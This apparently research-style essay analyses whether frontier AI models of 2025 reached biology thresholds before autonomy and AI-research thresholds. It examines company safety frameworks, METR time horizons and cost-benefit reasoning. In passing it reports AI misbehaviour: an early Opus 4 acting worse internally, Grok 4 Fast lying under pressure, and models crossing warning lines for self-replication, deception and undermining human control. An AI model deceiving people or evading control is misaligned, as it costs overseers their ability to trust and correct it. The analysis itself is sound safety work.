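Models in 2025 were clearly unable to take over a researcher's whole job, as GPT-5's score of 2 percent on OpenAI's internal problems and the views of Anthropic's staff both suggest. The evidence also suggests that they could not undermine human control, though it rests on a small number of challenges. There is much less evidence that they were far from the lower thresholds, which concern software tasks of a few hours and speeding up research, because one company had lost half of its tests and another had none.

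Only METR said how much room was left. It thought that its conclusions about GPT-5 thinking held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5 thinking. That improvement multiplied the time horizon by 1.5, so another would bring it to roughly 3 hours 20 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, and at that pace METR's assurance would cover about another four months.

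The danger might have been much further away than that, because METR gave only a minimum it was confident in. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk step within the margin. METR wrote that assessment under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

### Why a test before release comes late

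After assessing GPT-5 thinking, METR warned that a good test can still come at the wrong time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits ordinary products, whose dangers come mostly from malicious users or mass adoption. Biological misuse by customers is a danger of this kind.

The risks behind the autonomy thresholds can arise before a model is released to the public. Along with theft and sabotage, they include misuse by employees. A company may also let the model write code for its successors months before release.

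The late timing of the tests probably did little harm for the models of 2025, because if a finished model is below a threshold, its earlier versions usually were too. But this reasoning applies only to ability, not to behavior. The early version of Opus 4 was already running inside Anthropic, and it behaved worse than the version the company released.

METR wants companies to assess these risks before or during training, as Anthropic partly did with Opus 4, and to leave a margin for further progress. By July 2026 other evaluators were asking for outside tests during training as well. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, as writing that release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable misaligned model to do damage during training or internal testing.

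The 2025 documents are also limited as evidence of which risks come first because companies wrote them when deciding whether a product was safe to sell. That is the right time to catch misuse by customers, but the documents would not have covered a model that a company used only internally, however good it was at AI research.

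## Whether the biology and autonomy thresholds are equally hard to reach

To reach a biology threshold, a model has to help a person, while the AI research threshold, at least where Anthropic draws it, requires the model to do a person's whole job. Biology may therefore have come first simply because its thresholds were easier to reach.

### Helping a novice and replacing a researcher

The table gives the definitions in force when the companies released the four models. They come from Anthropic's May 2025 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and AGORA's copy of Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework. The one exception is the biology baseline in the last column, which Google DeepMind spelled out in its September 2025 version.

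| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lowest line | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
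| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| AI research, lower line | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its earlier rate |
| Compared with | No baseline | The same researchers in 2024 | Progress in 2020–2024 |
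| AI research, upper line | Two years of progress in one, at the average rate of 2018–2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automates all AI research and development at a competitive cost |

A model that can do nine tenths of a job may greatly help someone who can do the rest, but it has not automated the job.

The wording of each threshold also affects how easily a company can show that a model falls below it. A model that clearly fails at a routine part of the job cannot "fully automate" it, but a model that fails at one task might still "significantly help" a novice with another. Anthropic says it is unsure how to choose a specific CBRN threshold, and it works from a confidential list of abilities that would worry it. The difference in wording therefore explains some of the contrast between "could not rule out" in biology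 and "below the threshold" in autonomy.

The contrast is weaker at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose lower thresholds for AI research also concern how much help a model provides. These thresholds are the fairest comparison with biology, but they have the least published evidence because OpenAI gave no cutoff scores and Google DeepMind had no direct test of whether a model speeds up research.

The companies also disagree about where to set a threshold for AI research. Anthropic estimates that "effective compute", a measure of training power that counts better methods as well as more hardware, grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Its upper threshold is two years of that growth in one year, which is 35 times 35, rounded to 1,000-fold. A model that exactly doubled the pace of AI progress would therefore reach Anthropic's upper threshold but only Google DeepMind's lower one, give or take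 the difference in their baseline years.

The baseline also matters, because an earlier one makes a threshold easier to reach. OpenAI's biology threshold counts everything a model adds to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its self-improvement threshold uses researchers in 2024 as its baseline, and they already had OpenAI's models to work with. Google DeepMind's upper threshold compares the cost of automation with the cost of people "augmented by AI tools". As those tools improve, people become more productive and the threshold rises.

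An autonomy threshold written like a biology one would be met if the model significantly helped someone with basic technical training do machine-learning work, compared with the tools of 2021. Nobody ran that trial, but Opus 4 could fix about two in five of the bugs on Anthropic's software test, so it would probably be some help to a beginner. A biology threshold written like Anthropic's AI-research threshold would require the model to do the whole job alone. OpenAI's Critical level is close to this, since it covers a model that could produce a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

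### When models cross a line

A simple formula shows how much depends on where a company draws the line. Let T be the score at the threshold, c the present score and g the gain per month. If ability grows steadily, models will cross the threshold after

t = (T − c) / g

months. Only c and g describe the models. The company chooses T.

In an invented example, a company scores its models from 0 to 100 in each field. In biology, the threshold is 60, the current model scores 50, and scores rise by 2 points a month, so its models will reach the threshold in (60 − 50)/2 = 5 months. In autonomy, the threshold is 80, the current model scores 40, and scores rise by 4 points a month, so reaching the threshold will take (80 − 40)/4 = 10 months. The models reach the biology threshold first, even though their autonomy scores rise twice as fast.

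If the company lowers its autonomy threshold to 56 and changes nothing else, its models cross that threshold after (56 − 40)/4 = 4 months, a month before they cross the biology threshold. Any autonomy threshold below 60 would reverse the order with the same models.

METR's time horizons give a rough real example. They tend to grow exponentially, so the same formula applies with T, c and g on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew by half, to 2 hours 15 minutes, in the roughly four months between o3 and GPT-5 thinking. At that pace, models would reach a four-hour threshold about 6 months after GPT-5 and an eight-hour threshold after about 12. They had already passed a two-hour threshold. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and METR's figure for GPT-5 is a rough estimate. Still, whether models have already crossed the threshold or are a year away from it depends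 on where it is set between two and eight hours.

### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic also uses the range of two to eight hours for its checkpoint on software tasks. The checkpoint is a real example of a lower bar for autonomy, and Opus 4's results look quite different against it.

Under the policy, reaching the checkpoint has mild consequences. Anthropic aims for ASL-3 security, publishes an update on its progress, and starts testing for the full AI-research thresholds. But the Opus 4 system card calls the checkpoint the "ASL-3 autonomy threshold" and labels the entry-level researcher threshold ASL-4. By those labels, the checkpoint is the fair comparison for the biology threshold that Anthropic could not rule out.

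The policy and the system card define the checkpoint differently. The policy uses tasks that take an expert in the field two to eight hours, while the system card uses tasks that take an entry-level Anthropic engineer that long, and these tasks should usually be easier.

Opus 4 was over the cutoff on one of the two autonomy checkpoint tests and at about four-fifths of the cutoff on the other. In biology, Anthropic had treated a score just under the cutoff as too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic had made the autonomy checkpoint a full threshold and required the same proof, it would have struggled to show that Opus 4 fell below it. Its May 2025 announcement might then have named two dangers instead of one.

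Anthropic would have protected Opus 4 in much the same way, but people reading the announcement would have drawn a different lesson about which risks come first.

### How far Opus 4 was from each line

The developers' scores allow a more direct comparison. Anthropic published both a threshold and a score for many of its tests, so we can calculate how close Opus 4 came to each test's threshold.

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Share of the line |
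|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Long virology task 1 | 80% | 83% | 104% |
| Long virology task 2 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Planning trial | 2.8 times | 2.53 times | 90% |
| Weapons questions | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| **Autonomy** | | | |
| Removing near-duplicate lines | 20% of attempts | 33% of attempts | 163% |
| Hard software bugs | 21 of 42 | 16.6 | 79% |
| Speeding up training of a small model | 4 times | 3 times | 75% |
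| Compiler, basic cases | 90% | 64% | 72% |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.355 | 59% |

In the last column, the biology scores range from 63 to 104 percent of the line and the autonomy scores from 59 to 163 percent. These ranges do not show biology far ahead. Without the duplicate-removal task, biology looks somewhat closer to the line than autonomy does.

These percentages are not reliable evidence either way, because they depend on arbitrary scoring choices. The clearest example is the duplicate-removal task, which Opus 4 attempted 46 times. Anthropic counts successful attempts, and by that measure the model reached 163 percent of the threshold. But its median score on those attempts was 76.2 percent, which is 95 percent of the 80 percent score that counts as a success.

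For the virology tasks, the table uses the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds. Opus 4's scores on the two tasks are 166 percent and 144 percent of the lower threshold, which is a score of 50 percent. In the planning trial, an uplift of 1 means no help. Measured from 1 instead of 0, Opus 4 is 85 percent of the way to the threshold.

A model at 90 percent of one threshold may also take much longer to reach it than a model at 60 percent of another takes to reach its own. That depends on g, and the tests give extreme estimates of it. Uplift in the planning trial rose by one point between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Another rise of that size would take the next model well past the 2.8 threshold, since the remaining gap is about a quarter of a point. The score on the small research projects fell, and under the formula a falling score would never reach the threshold.

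Comparing models within one test is much safer than comparing results across tests, because no common unit relates a point of planning uplift to a correctly fixed bug. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 in the planning trial, which is some evidence of how the two models differ.

### How the companies redrew the lines

The first version of Anthropic's policy put biology and autonomy at the same level, ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2023). A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a list of tasks, which it had developed in consultation with the group that later became METR.

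In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the self-replication threshold with the checkpoint on software tasks. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but now believed that self-replication abilities at the level it had first considered "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". It also added a threshold for AI research, which a model could reach by either automating an entry-level researcher's job or dramatically speeding up progress. In March 2025, it split this threshold in two and added the higher CBRN threshold for help to state programmes.

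Anthropic published no score for Opus 4 on the 2023 list of replication tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have crossed the original autonomy threshold. Anthropic had dropped that threshold, which it once listed alongside the biology one, seven months before it activated ASL-3.

The other two companies made similar changes. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (2024) had an autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped it and added the two levels for undermining human control. In April 2025, OpenAI split up its "Model Autonomy" category. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, while self-replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories because OpenAI thought its account of how they would cause harm was not yet mature enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's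 *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* described key risk areas as "being downgraded and excluded".

Within about six months, all three companies stopped treating self-replication as an ability that would by itself require stronger safeguards. They did so before the decisions of mid-2025.

This does not mean that developers were moving the autonomy thresholds out of their models' reach. Google DeepMind changed its lower threshold for AI research from tripling the pace of algorithmic progress to doubling the pace of AI progress. Whether the new threshold is easier to reach depends on what counts as algorithmic. Anthropic's figure of 35-fold yearly growth is the product of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training. If only the 2.8 counts as algorithmic, tripling its pace raises it to 2.8 cubed, or about 22, and total growth to roughly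 280-fold a year. Doubling the pace of all three gives about 1,200-fold, so the new threshold is higher. If improvements after training also count as algorithmic, the old threshold works out at about 2,500-fold and the new one is lower.

Google DeepMind's upper autonomy threshold became easier to reach in 2025. The 2024 version required a model to automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs", while the 2025 version required only a competitive cost.

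Critics have been more worried about promises that companies dropped. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) describes one such case. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. When it released Opus 4, it had published ASL-4 thresholds but not the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that any change must go through its board.

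Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise, given in March 2025, was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This bears directly on which risks come first.

### Whether the lines mark equal danger

People who think the order is informative can reasonably reply that the companies meant each threshold to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, not to be as hard to reach as the others. If the thresholds are placed correctly, the one that models reach first shows which risk comes first, even if the other requires a larger advance in capability.

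Parts of the frameworks support this. OpenAI applies one definition of severe harm to all its categories, and High always means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises in every category to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet specified them. Anthropic's decision to demote self-replication also fits, since the company had concluded that this threshold was too low for the danger.

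The rest of OpenAI's text gives less support to the idea that the two thresholds are equally hard to reach. It associates High in biology with more frequent terrorist attacks. High in self-improvement is only a sign that acceleration "may be beginning", and its main purpose is to make sure that OpenAI has invested enough in safety and security before models reach Critical. The self-improvement threshold therefore marks an earlier stage of danger than the biology threshold. This strengthens the claim that biology came first. If GPT-5 thinking had not reached even an early warning for self-improvement, while OpenAI could not rule out that it would directly help with weapons, then biology was further ahead than the labels suggest. This argument works only if the model was near the biology threshold, which OpenAI had not shown conclusively.

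Google DeepMind recommends stricter security for its autonomy thresholds than for its biology threshold: level 2 for models that reach its CBRN threshold, level 3 for models that double the pace of AI progress and level 4 for models that automate AI research. The levels don't depend only on severity, because the company chose level 2 for biology partly because it considers poorly resourced attackers unlikely to steal a model. But it warns that anyone with enough computing power could use a model that automates AI research to reach abilities "much more powerful" than those behind its other thresholds. If its autonomy thresholds mark a greater danger than its biology threshold, the order in which models reach them is weak evidence of which danger comes first.

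In September 2025, Google DeepMind described its misalignment thresholds, which concern models undermining human control, as "illustrative only" and gave no rule for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

Outside reviewers have not been able to confirm that the biology and autonomy thresholds are set at the same severity. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because the companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Such words can cover very different levels of harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, while California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

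In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to make the companies' thresholds comparable and concluded that the companies had set them ad hoc, with limited justification. For misuse, they propose measuring expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm from each success. They found too little evidence to turn this measure into a threshold for biology. For automated AI research, they used the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, because the danger does not follow any one path. The paper therefore uses different measures for biology and AI research, and the companies published no way in 2025 to show that their thresholds for the two mark equal danger.

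Judging which risks come first by which thresholds are crossed first also requires every risk to have a threshold. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria: the route to harm is plausible, the relevant abilities can be measured, the consequences would be severe, the risk was not possible with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. These criteria are sensible for a working policy, but they favour dangers that specialists already understand well, such as biological weapons. OpenAI set no separate thresholds for self-replication or the undermining of safeguards, so its results for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 could not have shown either danger crossing a threshold before biology did.

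## What can be inferred from a precautionary decision

Even if the biology and autonomy thresholds marked equal danger, the companies' decisions to add safeguards would not directly establish which risk comes first, because a company can sensibly protect a model it thinks is probably harmless. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the Opus 4 decision in roughly this way in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a *TIME* article from the day of the release. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, only that it was too close to rule the risk out.

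### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A simple rule shows how little such a decision may reveal. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss that the safeguards would avert if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. A company that weighs costs against benefits should act when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

Suppose the safeguards cost $30 million, counting staff, computing and lost customers, and would avert an expected loss of $1 billion if the model has crossed the threshold. The company should then act whenever p, the probability that the model has crossed it, is above 3 percent ($30 million divided by $1 billion). It would do the same at 4 percent as at 95 percent, so an outsider who sees it act learns only that p is above 3 percent. If the outsider had initially considered every value of p equally plausible, their average estimate would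 rise from 50 percent to 51.5 percent.

A decision not to act would be much more informative, because it would put p below 3 percent. By this logic, people could learn more from Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 than from its release of Opus 4 under ASL-3, provided the company applied the same rule to both.

The cutoff is low in biology because the potential loss, L, is so large. Kaplan contrasted most terrorist attacks, which might kill 10 or 100 people, with COVID, which killed millions. If L in the example were $10 billion, the company should act at any probability p above 0.3 percent. Anthropic puts AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly" among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledges its staff disagree about the size of the risk.

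Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasons similarly about harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would bet against attacks happening the instant they become widely possible. He still sees a serious risk of a major attack, because the chances add up over millions of people and a few years. In the essay Axios quoted, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he stresses that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Someone can hold all these views and still want safeguards in place early.

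### The same probability in two fields

C and L depend on what safeguards are available. In biology, Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only "moderate compute overhead". Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was trying to block only the most dangerous kinds of biological misuse, such as those that could cause a pandemic. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost.

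The safeguards took significant effort to put in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, describes this effort in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Teams across the company had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same checks. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but the company was able to achieve it.

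Safeguards against a misaligned model were much less developed. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that preventing misuse by customers is far easier than preventing harm from misalignment, and that the companies' plans for misalignment were mostly vague. At its higher thresholds for weapons and AI research, Anthropic also called for protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic.

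The table extends the invented example to autonomy. The autonomy safeguards cost more, and they avert a smaller loss because they are untested and would prevent only part of the harm.

| | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguards (C) | $30 million | $80 million |
| Loss they would avert (L) | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Company acts if p is above | 3% | 20% |
| p × L when p is 10% | $100 million | $40 million |
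| Decision when p is 10% | Act | Do not act |

If the chance is 10 percent in each field, the company acts on biology but not on autonomy. It would do the same if the chance were 5 percent in biology and 15 percent in autonomy. Its decisions would then make biology look like the nearer danger when autonomy was actually nearer.

### Whether the companies weighed costs at all

One objection is that the companies' frameworks do not tell them to compare costs and benefits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels", and the company has to show that a model is far enough below a threshold before it can skip those measures. C is irrelevant under such a rule. Anthropic treated biology and autonomy differently because it could rule out that its model had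 reached the autonomy threshold, but not the biological one.

For the threshold of fully replacing a researcher, the objection is right. The models clearly failed at research work, so the probability p that they had crossed the threshold was low, however burdensome the safeguards would have been. Anthropic also had little reason to avoid finding that Opus 4 had crossed it, since Anthropic had already applied the required security to the model because of biological risks.

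The objection is weaker where the evidence was less clear, because someone has to decide how much proof is enough. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies claimed their previous models, including o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous biological abilities, but "certainly didn't show that". If OpenAI had strictly required proof, it would probably have needed safeguards for o3 in April, since o3 later scored about the same as GPT-5 thinking on SecureBio's tests. By August, OpenAI had built the safeguards. It has not said that this affected its judgment, but the timing fits the cost rule at least as well as a strict requirement to rule out the danger.

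The difficulty of implementing safeguards can also affect which safeguards count as adequate. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and presumes it could not have met the old version. Karnofsky's account is compatible with this, since he writes that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

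The frameworks do allow some weighing of costs and benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them, and Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In the rule, L is smaller when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

A policy that requires action regardless of the burden on a company can give the company a reason to let that burden influence its findings. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities behind its higher thresholds, because crossing one would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, and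 warn that it could have led to a misleading picture of the risk. This pressure concerned thresholds well above the ones at issue for Opus 4, so it gives more reason to distrust future statements that a model is below a threshold than to distrust those from May 2025.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a later and broader assessment of Opus 4, gave strong assurance against harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without anyone noticing, but weaker assurance against harm from a single action. No threshold in the company's policy covered single harmful actions, so Anthropic could rule out the model having reached its autonomy thresholds without ruling out such actions.

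### Whether three decisions make three findings

Three rival companies reached the same conclusion within eleven weeks, but the more evidence they shared, the less their agreement confirms it.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the models of mid-2025 could help novices make a weapon, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a company is three times as likely to activate safeguards if this is true as if it is false. One activation raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25 percent. Three independent activations multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 9, or 75 percent. But if the companies all relied on the same evidence, the second and third activations leave the probability at 25 percent.

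The companies' tests and sources of advice overlapped considerably. SecureBio, whose virology test all three used, also tested OpenAI's models directly and advised Anthropic on how attackers might use AI. The Frontier Model Forum organised a meeting where a wider group of experts advised Anthropic. Ho and Berg found that the same three public question sets dominated the industry's biology testing: the virology test, LAB-Bench, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. If high scores on these tests exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory, all three companies would have made the same mistake.

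The developers' policies also had a common origin. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and Williams and Freund write that many companies based theirs on Anthropic's. The earlier decisions may also have made the later ones easier. Once Anthropic had put biological safeguards on its best model, a competitor that released a similar model without them would have had to explain why.

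Some of the evidence was separate, such as Anthropic's planning trial and the judgments of the experts OpenAI and Google each consulted. The three decisions are therefore stronger evidence than one would be, but much weaker than three fully independent decisions. Nobody could check the companies' judgments against each other, either. For example, Ho and Berg note that nobody had run Anthropic's planning trial on OpenAI's o4-mini, which they consider broadly as capable as Opus 4.

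Even if the three companies' findings had been fully independent, together they would not be evidence that the models posed a biological risk, because each company found only that it could not rule that risk out. If all three had used tests that were too easy to pass, they would have reported the same uncertainty about a harmless model.

### What the companies stood to gain and lose

Safeguards can benefit a company even if its current model is harmless. If B stands for these benefits, the company should act when

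p > (C − B) / L.

In the biology example, a benefit of $20 million would lower the cutoff from 3 percent to 1 percent. If B is as large as C, the company should act even if it is certain that the model is safe.

Preparation for later models was one such benefit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it as a reason for acting. Anthropic also wanted its policy to be an internal "forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak. Once a company has built the safeguards, C also falls for every later model that can reuse them, so each new activation is weaker evidence about p.

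Developers also benefit from looking responsible when they activate safeguards. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* concluded from Anthropic's documents that the risks remained low, and suggested that a cynic might wonder about the marketing value of such warnings in a market with more than 1,700 models. Anthropic describes its version of this incentive as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best safeguards.

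Developers also had incentives against activating the safeguards. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, according to Perrigo, and Kaplan said that Anthropic did not want to affect customers. Some were affected anyway. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's article, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply stopped mid-sentence, apparently because the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter. The policies were also voluntary, so a company that broke its own would have faced no penalty except damage to its reputation.

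A company also bears only a small part of the harm from an attack. If Anthropic expected to bear a tenth of the $1 billion loss in the example, and cared about nothing else, it would act only when p was above 30 percent. Its decision to act would then suggest that it was seriously worried.

With the same invented numbers, the cutoff could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent, depending on the company's motives. The companies' emphasis on preparation suggests a cutoff towards the low end. But if preparation and publicity had been reason enough, Anthropic would have given Sonnet 4 the stronger safeguards too, so the test results must also have influenced the decision.

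### How commentators read the decisions

Nikki Teran of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave the most favourable reading. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence, and called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. She left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how quickly it could detect misuse.

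Teran was judging whether OpenAI had acted well, while The Stack was judging how dangerous Anthropic's models were, so they do not really contradict each other. If L is large enough, a company can be right to act on a risk that is probably small. Ho and Berg had judged the Opus 4 decision in much the same way.

A company can argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards keep people from using them. Stein-Perlman noted that companies had relied on the first argument until May 2025, but by late August Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all relied on the second for biology, so the quality of their safeguards began to matter. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence about their filters, Google DeepMind had published almost none, and most of the claims about security against theft were doubtful or missing.

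He considers misalignment and the theft of model weights much larger and harder problems than misuse through a company's own products, and he did not conclude that biology was the greater danger. He thinks such misuse is a fairly small problem because developers largely know how to prevent it, and because people will notice that it is serious before it becomes catastrophic, at which point companies can stop offering the models widely. He was worried by the biology safeguards because he treats them as an early indication of how companies will handle the larger problems.

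The claim that people will notice in time is the weakest part of Stein-Perlman's argument. Kaplan's concern was that a single attacker who got past the safeguards could cause a pandemic, and there might be no smaller attack beforehand to serve as a warning. But Karnofsky, who helped run Anthropic's side of the work, agrees with Stein-Perlman that being the first risk to require these safeguards does not make biology the most important one. He writes that help for novices with chemical and biological weapons is not in the category of highest stakes.

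Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but by February 2026 it had concluded that this mostly had not worked. It could show neither that the biological risk was low nor that it was high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity", and it admits that its uncertainty made for a weak public case. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would visibly cross. If Anthropic could not use its decision to convince others that the danger had arrived, an outsider has even less reason to treat the decision as proof.

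### Developers outside the three

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar decision a little later. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and announced in August that the model needed safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes narrow filters on all of the company's products. It goes further than the other three companies by stating outright that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making biological weapons. xAI's support for this is a paper by Brent and McKelvey, and its own tests were again question sets, including SecureBio's. So xAI's decision adds little independent evidence. It also gives the scale of potential harm as a reason for putting biology first, which is an argument about L.

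The same document includes a test of honesty. On 1,000 questions that pressure a model to say things it does not believe, Grok 4 Fast lied 47 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering. An instruction to be truthful reduced this to 21 percent, but xAI left it out of its own standard prompt and recommended that customers add it if truthfulness was especially important to them. Lying under pressure falls far short of undermining human control, so xAI may have been right to treat it less strictly than biological risks. But someone who looked only at which risks had mandatory filters would not learn how often the model lied in this test.

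Other developers did not activate biological safeguards, but this is not evidence that their models were safer. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models from those three developers and four others, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. All were available by 10 July. For each risk, the lab set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger, and no model crossed a red line.

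| Risk | Models over the yellow line |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models |
| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most |
| Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out most |

Like the American companies, the lab could not say whether models had crossed its line for biology. It also had yellow lines for self-replication and deception, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not, and it found that some models had already crossed them. Yellow lines are only early warnings, and the lab's test for uncontrolled AI research looked for hidden goals rather than the ability to do research, so its results are hard to compare with the companies' own. By the lab's measures, though, some warning signs for loss of control had appeared by the summer of 2025, while it was still unsure about biology.

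## Which thresholds later models reached, and which harms appeared

If biological risks came before autonomy risks in 2025, the uncertain findings on biology should later have become firm, and models should have reached the autonomy thresholds later or not at all. By December 2026, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had declared that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research. But Google DeepMind had concluded that its 2025 model was below the biology threshold, Anthropic still found it hard to determine whether its models had reached its own, and the clearest announcement that a model had reached a threshold was about cyberattacks.

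### Anthropic's autonomy tests run out

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 fell short of most of Anthropic's autonomy cutoffs. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" the cutoffs for the entry-level researcher threshold, so Anthropic could no longer use test scores alone to rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic still judged that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. It expected Opus 4.5 to have trouble investigating problems, working with colleagues and staying on course for several weeks, though it thought a model with very good supporting software might be close to doing the job.

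Anthropic also asked 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Claude for programming, and none thought Opus 4.5 could replace an entry-level researcher. This is firmer evidence than the four negative answers Anthropic had for Opus 4. If 15 percent of such users had believed Opus 4.5 could do this, the chance of 18 picked at random all saying no would have been only about 5 percent.

Opus 4.5 already had the security that this threshold required, because of concerns about biological risks. The threshold also required a written argument about misaligned goals. Anthropic then promised to write one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever the tests showed, to avoid "difficult calls about edge cases". Whether a model had reached the threshold therefore mattered less. Anthropic published the argument for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

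From February 2026, Anthropic was meeting the requirements of its first AI-research threshold without having found that any model had reached it, as it had done for biology less than nine months earlier. If the ASL-3 decision was a sign that the biological danger had arrived, then by the same logic the AI-research danger arrived in February 2026. The AI-research precautions are even weaker evidence of danger, though, because the company only had to add a report to its existing security.

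The automated tests had largely stopped being useful for Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, and thought the evidence was too limited. It found that the staff survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR had already found in its own research that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, although a model that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it could contribute to the same danger.

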